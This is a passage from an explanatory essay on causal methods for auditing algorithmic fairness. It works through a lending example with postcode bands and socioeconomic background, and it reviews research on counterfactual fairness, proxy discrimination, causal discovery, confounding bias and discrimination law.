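In a neighbourhood of 1,000 adults, a $10,000 rise in one loan applicant's income raises the average income by only $10. A decision that affects many neighbours at once can have a larger effect. A lender that refuses everyone in the flagged band might make the area poorer, and so change the background of the next generation of applicants. Dated nodes can represent this feedback, but the auditor would need data that follow places over time, which a file of individual applicants does not provide.

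Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to show what can go wrong when a policy looks only at group membership. Applicants come from a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are relatively more common in the poor one. Scores depend on the region, and within a region they do not depend on the group. The college reserves more than a proportional share of its places for the minority. (The US Supreme Court ruled out racial quotas of this kind in 1978.)

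Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 100 places, 30 of them reserved for the minority. The college then admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of majority applicants. The proof assumes these rates are the same in both regions, so a minority applicant from the rich region has to be in the top 15% there, and a majority applicant from the poor region has to be in the top 8.75% there. Which of them needs the higher score depends on how much scores differ between the regions. If 12% of the rich region's applicants reach the majority applicant's cutoff, that cutoff is higher than the minority applicant's. If 20% reach it, it is lower. The quota is therefore more likely to disadvantage poor majority applicants when the regions are nearly equal, which Tang and colleagues call a counter-intuitive paradox.

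The paradox seems to depend on admission rates being equal across regions, which is not among the model's stated assumptions. If the college instead set one cut-off score for each group, a majority applicant from the poor region would need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region, however unequal the regions were. Either way, an auditor whose graph had a node for group but none for region could not see this disadvantage.

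The empirical results show differences within groups but are weaker evidence of what causes them. In Californian census data, Black women's incomes skew lower in places with a high score on the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by disadvantage. The index is partly based on residents' incomes, so some pattern like this was bound to appear.

The second data set covers about 45,000 patients of one US health system. White women in deprived areas had their first breast screening more than three years later on average than White women in well-off areas, although the same guideline applied to both. Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 new screenings in the poor region. Replacing its existing age pattern with the rich region's raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. This assumes that some policy could transfer the pattern. The records as described had deprivation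 scores for areas but no personal incomes, so the delay might reflect the women's own poverty more than where they lived. The paper cites a randomised housing experiment in which moving improved people's physical health, which is better evidence that place itself matters.

Tang and colleagues respond to the objection that graphs starting from race already include the neighbourhood, as a mediator between race and the outcome. They argue that changing race in such a graph is not the same as changing the neighbourhood, and that a person's race is not a plausible cause of local conditions. A graph can still have an arrow from ethnicity to background, because ethnicity can affect where a family lives without causing the pollution there. To represent both facts, the graph needs separate nodes for the conditions in a place and for who lives there. Tang and colleagues call for multi-layer causal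 models that combine personal and contextual variables.

Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, had already built a model of this kind. They count a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person had the advantaged values of both a personal and a neighbourhood-level attribute, with the effects of that change followed only along causal paths considered unfair. In simulated data, correcting for both levels brought the difference between actual and counterfactual predictions close to zero and reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 91.5%. Most of the difference remained when they corrected for the personal attribute alone or treated the neighbourhood variable as personal. The data came from the same graph that the method assumed, so the simulation tests the arithmetic more than how the method works in practice.

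The method requires a known graph, linear relationships and no unmeasured confounding. It also excludes any neighbourhood variable that depends on the residents' own characteristics, such as mean income, to avoid loops in the graph. This would rule out most deprivation scores, which are often the only neighbourhood data an auditor can get, although a score from a census that predates the applicant's arrival would avoid the loop. For a real example, Mhasawade and Chunara used the Adult data, where nationality had to serve as the variable above the personal level.

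### What algorithms can recover

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Causal discovery algorithms search this space for graphs that match the data, for example by comparing the independences each graph implies with those in the data.

In the lending example, background, postcode and default are all associated with one another, but postcode and default are independent given background. Three graphs imply exactly this:

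X ← S → Y

X → S → Y

Y → S → X

Data from more applicants would not help to choose between the remaining graphs. The algorithm has still ruled out a direct link between postcode and default, as well as the collider X → S ← Y, in which postcode and default would be unrelated overall. In general, such algorithms can find which variables are directly linked and where the colliders are, but they often cannot determine which way the other arrows point. Here time order determines their direction, because neither a present address nor a default can change the childhood that came before it.

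The algorithm that Valério and colleagues use assumes that the data include every common cause, that selection has not distorted the sample, and that no independence is a coincidence (faithfulness). Audits tend to violate all three assumptions. Background is often missing from the data, and a lender has repayment records only for people who received loans. Faithfulness can fail when an automated decision is an exact function of its inputs. For the lender, postcode and decision carry the same information, so no algorithm could determine from the data which of them background affects directly. It is better to leave the decision out of the search and draw its part of the graph from the system's specification.

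In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard procedures on the Adult data. PC starts with links between all the variables and removes those that independence tests contradict. It produced a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes, for example through marital status and working hours. GES, which adds and removes arrows to improve a score for fit, also gave a direct arrow from sex but no path from race to salary. FCI works like PC but allows for unrecorded common causes. Of the paths to salary from race, sex, age and marital status, it fully directed only the one from marital status.

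Zanna and colleagues conclude only that GES identified no path from race to pay in these data, whereas someone who ran only GES might report that race does not affect pay. They do not claim that the three graphs are equally credible. The data contain nothing on inherited wealth or unequal access to education, and PC and GES assume that no missing variable of this sort is a common cause. FCI does not make that assumption, so its mostly unresolved graph is probably the most accurate picture of what the data can support.

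A narrower method needs only two independence tests. Ferrara, working with Abrate, Vitale and Bonchi, pairs the test for people with the same inputs with a simpler one, of whether the protected attribute (A) and the ranking are associated at all. Treating the ranking as the decision, the results sort the possible graphs like this:

| | Independent given the inputs | Associated given the inputs |
|---|---|---|
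| Independent overall | No influence | Impossible |
| Associated overall | Indirect influence, A → X → D | Direct influence, A → D |

If we use background in place of the protected attribute, we can correctly infer from the lender's figures that the influence of background on approval is indirect, because the two are associated overall but not within a postcode band.

The proof assumes that the system had no information beyond the recorded inputs and the attribute, and that nothing causes the attribute. The second assumption rules out any hidden common cause of the attribute and the inputs. It fails for political belief in the earlier hiring example, where the true graph is A ← S → X → D. The tests give the same results for this graph as for A → X → D, so the auditor would wrongly report that belief indirectly influences the decision. The assumption is safer for ethnicity but can still fail,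 because a person's ethnicity depends on their parents' ethnicity, which may also have affected the family's wealth.

On the Adult data, this method classifies race as a direct influence on income, whereas GES found no path from race to salary. "Direct" means only that the recorded features do not account for the association between race and income, and the data omit many things that affect income.

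### Working with an uncertain graph

An auditor who can't settle on one graph can repeat the analysis on several. Valério and colleagues resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, keep every graph that matches its output, and calculate the fairness measure under each. In a simulation with one protected attribute and two features, 100 samples gave 327 graphs. Requiring the attribute to come before the features reduced this to 109. This one fact about time order also removed most of the variance across graphs in one model's scores for the same people, which fell from an average of 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding the arrow from the attribute to one of the features reduced the variance further, to 0.0001, but also lowered the measured discrimination. A narrow range of results may only mean that an assumption, right or wrong, has excluded the graphs that would have widened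 it.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) looks for advice to refused applicants that holds up across candidate graphs. It reports that Singh and colleagues instead weight each graph by how well it fits the data. These weights are unlikely to separate graphs that imply the same independences, such as the lender's three, because those usually fit equally well. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026), Chikahara sorts variables into clusters and learns only the arrows between clusters. This seems well suited to background, since income, wealth and parents' education could form one cluster and the auditor would not need to know how they affect one another. Clustering would not help with a component of background that nobody recorded.

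People who disagree politically can also draw different graphs of the same system. Lam draws a separate graph for each view of where bias enters a system, which is useful if the views differ over whether an arrow exists. If people agree on the arrows but disagree about whether a path is permissible, a new graph will not settle the argument.

Zanna and colleagues propose recording what remains uncertain on a form that they call a Causal Card, which goes with the audit's conclusion to whoever has to act on it. It has six fields. For the lender, a card might look like this:

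| Field | Entry for the lender |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | The lender approves or refuses loans by postcode band. Claim: living in the flagged band does not affect default |
| Graph | S → X, S → Y, X → D, drawn by hand from time order and the system's specification |
| Assumptions and omissions | No common cause of postcode and default other than background; background recorded only as low or high; no data on divorce |
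| Stability | The claim could fail if a hidden cause offsets a real effect of the band, or if an effect is too small for the data to show |
| Status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | The lender stops describing the band as a cause of default, and collects data on wealth and divorce for a sample of applicants |

Each claim on the graph has its own status, which can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. On the same graph, the claim that background affects the decision only through postcode would be stable, because it rests on the system's specification. Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether the cards change what institutions do. They also give no general rule for which rival graphs a card has to consider, so a lender filling in its own card could leave out inconvenient ones.

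## When a socioeconomic path counts as discrimination

The lender's graph does not yet include a protected attribute, A. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants have A = 1 and 500 have A = 0, and low-background applicants are more common in the A = 1 group. The postcode rule stays the same, so in each group the lender approves 20% of low-background applicants and 80% of high-background ones.

| | Low background | High background | Both |
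|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 350 applicants, 70 approved | 150 applicants, 120 approved | 500 applicants, 190 approved (38%) |
| Group 0 | 150 applicants, 30 approved | 350 applicants, 280 approved | 500 applicants, 310 approved (62%) |

The approval rate is 24 points lower in group 1, but applicants of the same background are approved at the same rate in both groups. Background therefore accounts for the gap arithmetically, and the lender will want to use this as a defence. Whether it is a defence depends partly on how group 1 came to have more members from low socioeconomic backgrounds.

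### The same table from two graphs

If A is political belief, as in the hiring example of Binkyte and colleagues, background influences the attribute:

A ← S → X → D

Changing people's beliefs would not change their backgrounds or postcodes. The lender would approve 50% of applicants whichever of the two beliefs everyone held, so the whole 24-point gap is due to confounding.

If A is ethnicity, and past exclusion from jobs and housing has left families in group 1 poorer, the arrow points the other way:

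A → S → X → D

Now the lender would approve 38% of applicants if everyone belonged to group 1 and 62% if everyone belonged to group 0. Background is a mediator, and the entire 24-point gap is an indirect effect of ethnicity.

An auditor can't distinguish these two graphs using the lender's files alone, but can usually do so using time order, because ethnicity comes before childhood circumstances and political belief mostly comes after them. Some attributes, such as religion, are harder to place. Parents' wealth may influence whether someone keeps the religion they grew up in, and their religion may then affect what they earn. In that case, part of the gap is confounding and part is an effect of religion.

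Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding whether an indirect effect counts as discrimination.

### Proxies and resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of variables that a protected attribute affects. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory, such as choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. A proxy is one that the auditor thinks should not affect the decision, such as a name. These labels are moral judgements that cannot be derived from the data.

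A sceptical auditor objects to every directed path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable lies on it. Kilbertus and colleagues call the remaining paths "unresolved discrimination". A benevolent auditor accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy. If neither auditor has labelled any variable in the ethnicity graph as resolving or as a proxy, the sceptic rejects the postcode rule and the benevolent auditor accepts it. If they agree that background is resolving and postcode is a proxy, the sceptic accepts the rule and the benevolent auditor rejects it.

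The test for proxy discrimination uses an intervention. A decision shows none if

P(D | do(X = flagged)) = P(D | do(X = not flagged))

The lender would approve nobody in one case and everybody in the other, so the rule fails as badly as possible. In the political belief graph, however, postcode can't be a proxy in this sense, because belief doesn't affect it, even though postcode predicts belief as well as it predicts ethnicity. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes statistical proxies from causal ones. Postcode is a statistical proxy in both graphs, but a causal proxy only for ethnicity.

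Dropping a proxy from the inputs removes its influence only if the proxy does not affect the other inputs. Suppose the lender switches to a credit score, and living in the flagged band lowers a person's score by 20 points because local lenders don't report repayments. The postcode would still affect the decision through the score, even if the lender deleted the postcode field. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep the field and use it to cancel the effect, here by adding 20 points for residents of the band.

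A lender that corrects scores for the effect of postcode should not assume that this effect equals the average gap in scores. If residents of a postcode score 50 points lower on average, 30 of those points may come from their backgrounds, and they would have lost those 30 at any address. Adding back all 50 would remove some of the influence of background as well as that of the postcode. This may be a good policy, but it differs from correcting for postcode alone, and the lender would need a causal estimate to know which policy it had adopted.

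Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based on data alone can generally determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even once the auditor has chosen the resolving variables. They construct two models with the same data and the same best score. In one, the attribute affects the score only through the resolving variable, while in the other it also affects the score through unresolved paths. Their models match only because of a coincidental independence. The lender's two graphs match without such a coincidence, so the problem is probably more common than the proof suggests.

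### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues ask about individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write U for all the unrecorded influences on a person, and D_{A←a′}(U) for the decision that someone with those influences would receive if A were a′. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with inputs x and attribute a, every decision d and every other value a′,

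P(D_{A←a}(U) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_{A←a′}(U) = d | X = x, A = a)

To do the calculation for a refused applicant from group 1, the auditor first uses the record to infer what the unrecorded influences probably were. The auditor then changes the group to 0 and recalculates everything that depends on it, which in the ethnicity graph means background, postcode and decision.

To calculate how many of the people refused in group 1 the lender would have approved had they belonged to group 0, the auditor needs the equations behind the graph's arrows as well as the graph. The simplest assumptions are that nobody would have a worse background in group 0 and that a high background never moves anyone into the flagged band. Of the 500 people in group 1, 200 would then have had a high background instead of a low one, and 60% of those, or 120, would have lived outside the band instead of inside it.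 So the lender would have approved 120 (39%) of the 310 people it refused in group 1 had they belonged to group 0.

Other equations produce the same table but a larger share. At the extreme, the lender would have approved all 310 applicants it refused and refused all 190 it approved. No data could rule this out, although it sounds absurd for ethnicity, and Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally untestable. They still prefer the individual definition because an average effect of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

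"Counterfactual Fairness" also proves a lemma that makes the definition easier to apply. A decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on non-descendants of A, which are variables that A does not affect directly or through other variables. In the political belief graph, background and postcode are both non-descendants, so the postcode rule is fair even though it approves 38% of one group and 62% of the other. In the ethnicity graph, both are descendants, so the lender has no usable input under this lemma.

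Kusner and colleagues suggest estimating the unrecorded influences and basing decisions on those estimates. They tried this on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from an estimate of each student's knowledge, which they assumed was independent of race and sex. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the inputs, a fairly small loss of accuracy. But their model has no variable for socioeconomic background. If private tutoring raised some white students' test scores and grades, the estimate of knowledge would include that advantage, and poorer white students would get no correction.

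Another of their examples brings background in explicitly. A city wants to predict crime by neighbourhood from arrest records:

A → X → Y, X ← U → Y

Segregated housing makes neighbourhood (X) depend on race (A), and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests (Y). U represents the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. Kusner and colleagues recommend basing predictions on U instead of on neighbourhood. This is fair by their definition because the graph has no arrow from race to U. If race affects a family's economic position, the graph needs that arrow and the recommendation fails. An auditor who follows the example without checking for this effect could approve poverty as an input.

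In a linear version of this graph, the city's prediction can be unfair if it uses both neighbourhood and race. Let α be the effect of race on neighbourhood and θ the effect of neighbourhood on arrests. If θ were zero, the regression's weight on race would exactly cancel the effect of race on neighbourhood, and the prediction would be fair. Otherwise, a one-unit change in race changes the prediction by αθ, the effect that passes through the neighbourhood.

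The definition has a loophole because it permits decisions based on the *causes* of a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues reply that in such a case the list of protected attributes is wrong and should normally include those causes. If race is protected, for instance, the mother's race should be too. Suppose parents' ethnicity determines both the applicant's ethnicity and the family's wealth, and the applicant's own ethnicity has no effect on background. The lender's postcode rule would then pass, because background would not be a descendant of the applicant's ethnicity. Once the auditor adds parents' ethnicity to the list, the rule fails.

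Applied to political belief, the same remedy would add socioeconomic background to the list of protected attributes, because background causes belief in the hiring example. The correlation that Binkyte and colleagues excuse as confounding would then count as unfair. Kusner and colleagues say only that the list should typically include the causes of protected attributes, so an auditor could make an exception for belief, but would need a reason why background itself deserves no protection.

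### Judging one path at a time

Path-specific effects let an auditor accept some routes and reject others. Binkyte and colleagues define the effect along a set of paths π as

P(approve, with A = 1 along π and A = 0 elsewhere) − P(approve, with A = 0)

The lender has only one path, so the effect is 38% − 62%, or −24 points. If it also considered existing debts, there would be a second path from ethnicity through background to the decision. An auditor who accepted debts as an input but not postcodes would have to imagine applicants with the postcodes they would have in group 1 and the debts they would have in group 0. No real applicant is in that position, so the estimated effect depends on the assumed equations.

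In a longer version of their hiring example, Binkyte and colleagues let political belief affect selection through community service and home address. They treat community service as an explaining variable, which an employer can cite to justify a gap, and home address as a proxy, which an employer typically can't cite. They add that when a path has several mediators in sequence, one explaining variable is enough to make the effect acceptable. If background is an explaining variable and postcode is a proxy, the lender's decision would be acceptable under this rule but not under the proxy test of Kilbertus and colleagues. The rule seems too lenient, because a firm could justify almost any proxy by finding an explaining variable earlier on the path.

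In discussing Berkeley admissions, Kusner and colleagues treat the effect of gender on choice of department as acceptable if the applicant controls that choice. This reasoning does not extend to background, since nobody chooses their parents' income, and it extends to postcodes only for people who could afford to live elsewhere. A lender that wants to call background a resolving variable therefore needs a different argument, perhaps that it has to price risk whatever the cause.

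The criteria give these verdicts on the postcode rule:

| Criterion | If A is political belief (S → A) | If A is ethnicity (A → S) |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved discrimination | None | Present, unless background or postcode is resolving |
| Proxy discrimination | None, as belief does not affect postcode | Present if postcode is a proxy |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fair, unless background joins the protected attributes | Unfair |
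| Path-specific effect | No causal path | −24 points, acceptable only if the path is |

### Whether ethnicity can be separated from social position

These criteria treat ethnicity and background as separate nodes, which some philosophers and legal scholars think misrepresents what ethnicity is. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argued that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it. On this view, finding that race made a difference to a decision is not enough to detect discrimination. Detecting it also requires an account of the social practices that make up the racial categories, and a moral theory of fair treatment given those practices.

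Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, applied the argument to causal graphs. They criticize modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without altering the rest. They use being Catholic as an analogy. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start attending a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. They think this is a mistake, because the practices are part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Mass remains part of the religion even when an individual Catholic skips it.

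If living in poorer districts with less wealth is likewise part of what it means to belong to group 1 in the lender's society, the arrow A → S does not connect two separate things. Comparing the groups at the same background then removes part of the attribute under study, so even if the gap disappears within each background, that would not show that ethnicity is irrelevant.

Many social scientists avoid the question of what ethnicity is by studying how decision-makers respond to *perceived* ethnicity. For example, they send employers identical CVs under different names and compare the replies. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) points out that researchers compare names such as Greg and Jamal, rather than Katie and Claire, because the first pair evokes a social hierarchy. The lender's system receives no name or other sign of ethnicity apart from the postcode, so changing only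 the perceived ethnicity on an application changes no decisions. This approach is therefore not much use for auditing the lender, because it finds zero effect while the 24-point gap remains.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, also object to the common practice of adjusting for socioeconomic status to isolate the effect of race. This practice assumes either that perceiving someone's race creates no beliefs about their economic position, or that researchers should remove the effect of those beliefs. The first assumption looks implausible, since experiments have found that names associated with Black Americans trigger beliefs about economic status. The second needs a moral reason, which researchers seldom give.

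Matching on other facts doesn't solve the problem either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a prosecutor who reads that two people, one Black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn. Although the location matches, the prosecutor may be surprised by the white arrestee's presence there but not by the Black arrestee's. In their view, deciding which facts must match before two people deserve the same treatment is a moral choice. An auditor makes such a choice when comparing applicants from the same postcode band.

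The latest reply grants much of this and keeps the causal method. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides have assumed, wrongly, that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. On his account, membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white arrestee in Brownsville is untypical but still white. Researchers can therefore define a whole family of effects. Let y(z, v) be the response to a file with racial category z and other traits v. Each effect in the family averages differences of the form

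y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

The possible comparisons range from the all-else-equal effect, where v and v′ have the same distribution, to the within-race effect, where each follows the distribution found within its own category. The choice of comparison changed the result when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic voters judged political candidates. The all-else-equal effect of a candidate's being Hispanic was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

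The lender's table has the same structure. The difference in approval is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of backgrounds, and −24 points if each keeps its own. Leavitt would call both differences effects of ethnicity and ask the auditor to justify choosing one over the other. His method is most reliable when a researcher assigns the files at random. Nobody assigned backgrounds to the lender's applicants, but the lender's rule is known, so an auditor can calculate how it would treat any file.

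Others answer the objection differently. Kusner and colleagues consider denying that race can be a cause counterproductive. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops the modularity assumption and uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave the causal laws intact and attribute hypothetical changes to different starting conditions.

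The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that choosing the comparison requires a theory of society and of justice, and Leavitt says that statistics can't make the choice. The objection mainly undermines the inference from "no gap within backgrounds" to "no discrimination". It matters much less to the question about background, because the 60-point difference in approval between low and high backgrounds doesn't depend on what ethnicity is.

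### What the law protects

Discrimination law mostly concerns whether decisions disadvantage particular groups. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights both list social origin and property among the prohibited grounds. But the Convention binds states, and the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, so a loan applicant would struggle to use either against a private lender. The EU's equality directives, which reach private firms through national law, cover sex, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not socioeconomic background.

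Some national laws protect certain socioeconomic characteristics directly. France forbids discrimination based on place of residence or on vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation, so an applicant there could challenge the postcode rule without mentioning ethnicity. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, but not because their income is low or their parents are poor.

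Where the law does not protect socioeconomic background itself, an applicant from a low socioeconomic background has to rely on the overlap between that background and a protected group. Under EU law, they can claim direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, and a firm can almost never justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, but the rule is lawful if the firm can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

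A neutral-looking criterion can amount to direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Weerts and colleagues find no settled test for this. British judges have asked for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the characteristic. The postcode rule fails that test, since 190 of the 500 people it refuses belong to group 0. The EU Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. It accepted that a workplace ban on large religious or political signs could be direct discrimination, although some people wear such signs for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* it refused to treat a person's country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin, so it would probably not find the postcode rule directly discriminatory either.

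In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters about six metres up, out of reach, throughout a district where mostly Roma people lived. Customers elsewhere had theirs at an ordinary height. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The complainant, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, but the Court held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and otherwise could be indirect discrimination unless the company justified it. The Court left those findings to the Bulgarian court.

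*CHEZ* could help the 190 refused applicants from group 0, who live in the flagged band and are disadvantaged along with everyone else there. The lender's motive also matters under *CHEZ*. If the lender drew its bands with ethnicity in mind, the presence of people from group 0 in the flagged band would not defeat a discrimination claim. If an algorithm drew the bands from default data alone, a claim of indirect discrimination is more likely. The claimant would then need to show the disadvantage, but not whether ethnicity caused the difference in background or the other way round.

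Weerts and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz to reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for inputs that predict the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and the outcome. By that standard, the lender's rule is a borderline case even when the attribute is ethnicity. Within each group, the default rate is about 8 percentage points higher in the flagged band than outside it, compared with 9 points overall. Postcode would predict default nearly as well if everyone belonged to the same ethnic group, because most of its predictive power comes from differences in background within each group.

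The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. As Phenomenal World describes the process, the claimant first shows a disproportionate effect. The 38% and 62% figures would be the obvious evidence. The lender can answer that postcode serves a legitimate business purpose because it predicts default. The claimant then has to propose an alternative that serves that purpose with less disparity. This could be difficult, since a substitute that predicts default by tracking background will tend to recreate the gap. A record of each applicant's past rent payments might do better if it distinguished between people of the same background.

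Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable.

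The guidance comes from one side of a political dispute and creates no new rights. But lenders in those 14 states can learn from it that their own attorney general may still act on a gap like the one between 38% and 62%, whatever federal agencies do. The protected characteristics it lists include race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, sex, gender, sexuality, age and religion, but not income or family background. An applicant whose only complaint is a poor childhood would therefore need to find protection elsewhere.

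## Measuring confounding when background is recorded

If the lender records each applicant's background, an auditor can measure how much of an association comes from background. The basic method is adjustment, which compares people of the same background and then averages the results over the backgrounds of all applicants.

### The adjustment formula

Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which variables to adjust for. A set of variables Z meets the criterion for a cause X and an outcome Y if X affects nothing in Z, directly or through other variables, and Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. Then

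P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In the lender's graph, the only back-door path between postcode and default is X ← S → Y. Background blocks it and does not depend on the postcode, so Z can be background alone. Half of all applicants have low background, so the result is the same for both bands:

20% × 0.5 + 5% × 0.5 = 12.5%

The observed default rates are averages of the same two numbers, but weighted by the mix of backgrounds in each band:

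Flagged: 20% × 0.8 + 5% × 0.2 = 17%

Not flagged: 20% × 0.2 + 5% × 0.8 = 8%

Adjustment changes only the weights. Here it removes the whole 9-point difference, so all of it is spurious. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) also measures the spurious part for each value of X by comparing the rate if everyone had that value with the rate among people who do have it. On this measure, the flagged band looks 4.5 points riskier than it is, and the other band looks 4.5 points safer.

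Adjustment leaves a real effect in place. If living in the flagged band added 4 points to everyone's risk of default, the default rate there would be 24% for low-background applicants and 9% for high-background ones. The observed rates would be 21% in the band and 8% outside it. Adjusting for background would change them to 16.5% and 12.5%, so 4 points of the 13-point difference would be real and 9 spurious.

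The adjusted difference is also less precise than the raw one. With the lender's 1,000 applicants, its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the raw difference. The data are therefore compatible with a real effect of up to about 5 points in either direction, and an auditor should report that margin along with the estimate of zero.

### Formulas for the size of the bias

The same 9 points are the omitted variable bias from deleting background. This bias equals the effect of background on default (0.15) times the difference between the bands in the share of low-background applicants (0.6). Each factor corresponds to one arrow of the fork X ← S → Y. If either arrow is missing, the bias is zero, and if the two effects have opposite signs, the bias is negative and can hide a real effect.

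Binkytė and colleagues write the linear formula in terms of the arrows themselves:

bias = (variance of S ÷ variance of X) × (effect of S on X) × (effect of S on Y)

For the lender, the two variances are equal and the effects are 0.6 and 0.15. Binkytė and colleagues conclude from simulations that changing the confounder's effect on the supposed cause (p) alters the bias more than an equal change in its effect on the outcome (q). Their formula suggests the reverse, because the bias in their simulations is pq ÷ (1 + p²), which rises in proportion to q but levels off as p approaches 1.

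When several confounders are independent and the variables are scaled to have variance 1, the products add up. An auditor who tests wealth, income and parents' education one at a time may therefore find that each accounts for little of a gap, even though together they account for most of it.

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups of equal size, Binkytė and colleagues derive a closed formula, meaning one that gives the bias directly from a few rates:

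bias = (1 − P(z₀ | a₀) − P(z₁)) × (α − β + γ − δ)

Here z₀ and z₁ are low and high background, and a₀ is group 0. The Greek letters are approval rates: α and β for low- and high-background members of group 0, and γ and δ for low- and high-background members of group 1. The lender approves 38% of group 1 and 62% of group 0. If A is political belief, so that background influences A, the formula gives

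(1 − 0.3 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.8) = 0.2 × (−1.2) = −0.24

This is the whole gap. The 0.2 is half the difference between the groups' shares of low-background applicants (70% and 30%), and the −1.2 is the sum of the effects of low background on approval in the two groups, −0.6 each. The result is therefore the same as 0.4 × (−0.6), another product of two arrows. The bias is zero if background is unrelated to the group, if it has no effect on approval, or if its effects in the two groups cancel. They cancel, for example, if the system favours rich conservatives over poor ones as much as it favours poor liberals over rich ones.

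The formula would also give −0.24 for the ethnicity version of the lender's table. But background is a mediator in that version, so the −0.24 is the effect of ethnicity, not a bias in measuring it.

Binkytė and colleagues applied these ideas to standard fairness data sets, using causal graphs from discovery algorithms. Single confounders made little difference, but in a Dutch census data set the confounders together could cancel out the entire disparity. This suggests that testing variables one by one can mislead, but it is weak evidence about Dutch society. The protected attribute is sex, and a confounder would have to be a cause of a person's sex, which is hard to imagine for anything in a census. Binkytė and colleagues accept that they can't claim their graphs are correct.

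### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

A gap between groups can include all three kinds of influence. Plečko and Bareinboim show in the published version of *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024) that statistical measures alone cannot separate them, even with unlimited data. With a causal graph, an auditor can use a decomposition that *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) credits to a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim.

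Write D(1) for the decision a person would receive if they belonged to group 1, and D(0) for group 0. Write D(1, M(0)) for the decision if they belonged to group 1 but their mediators, such as postcode, had the values they would take in group 0. The parts are

direct = P(D(1, M(0)) | A = 0) − P(D(0) | A = 0)

indirect = P(D(1) | A = 0) − P(D(1, M(0)) | A = 0)

spurious = P(D(1) | A = 1) − P(D(1) | A = 0)

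where P is the probability of approval. They add up to the observed gap, P(D | A = 1) − P(D | A = 0). (The published formulas give the indirect and spurious parts the opposite sign and subtract them.) In words, the auditor starts with the people in group 0 and asks what would happen if the lender treated them as members of group 1, then lets their mediators change as well, and finally compares them with the people who are actually in group 1.

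The gap under the lender's own rule has no direct part. But suppose staff override the system and refuse a random half of the group 1 applicants it would have approved. Approval in group 1 then falls from 38% to 19%, and the gap grows to 43 points.

| Part of the gap | If A is political belief (S → A) | If A is ethnicity (A → S) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −31 points | −31 points |
| Indirect | 0 | −12 points |
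| Spurious | −12 points | 0 |
| Total | −43 points | −43 points |

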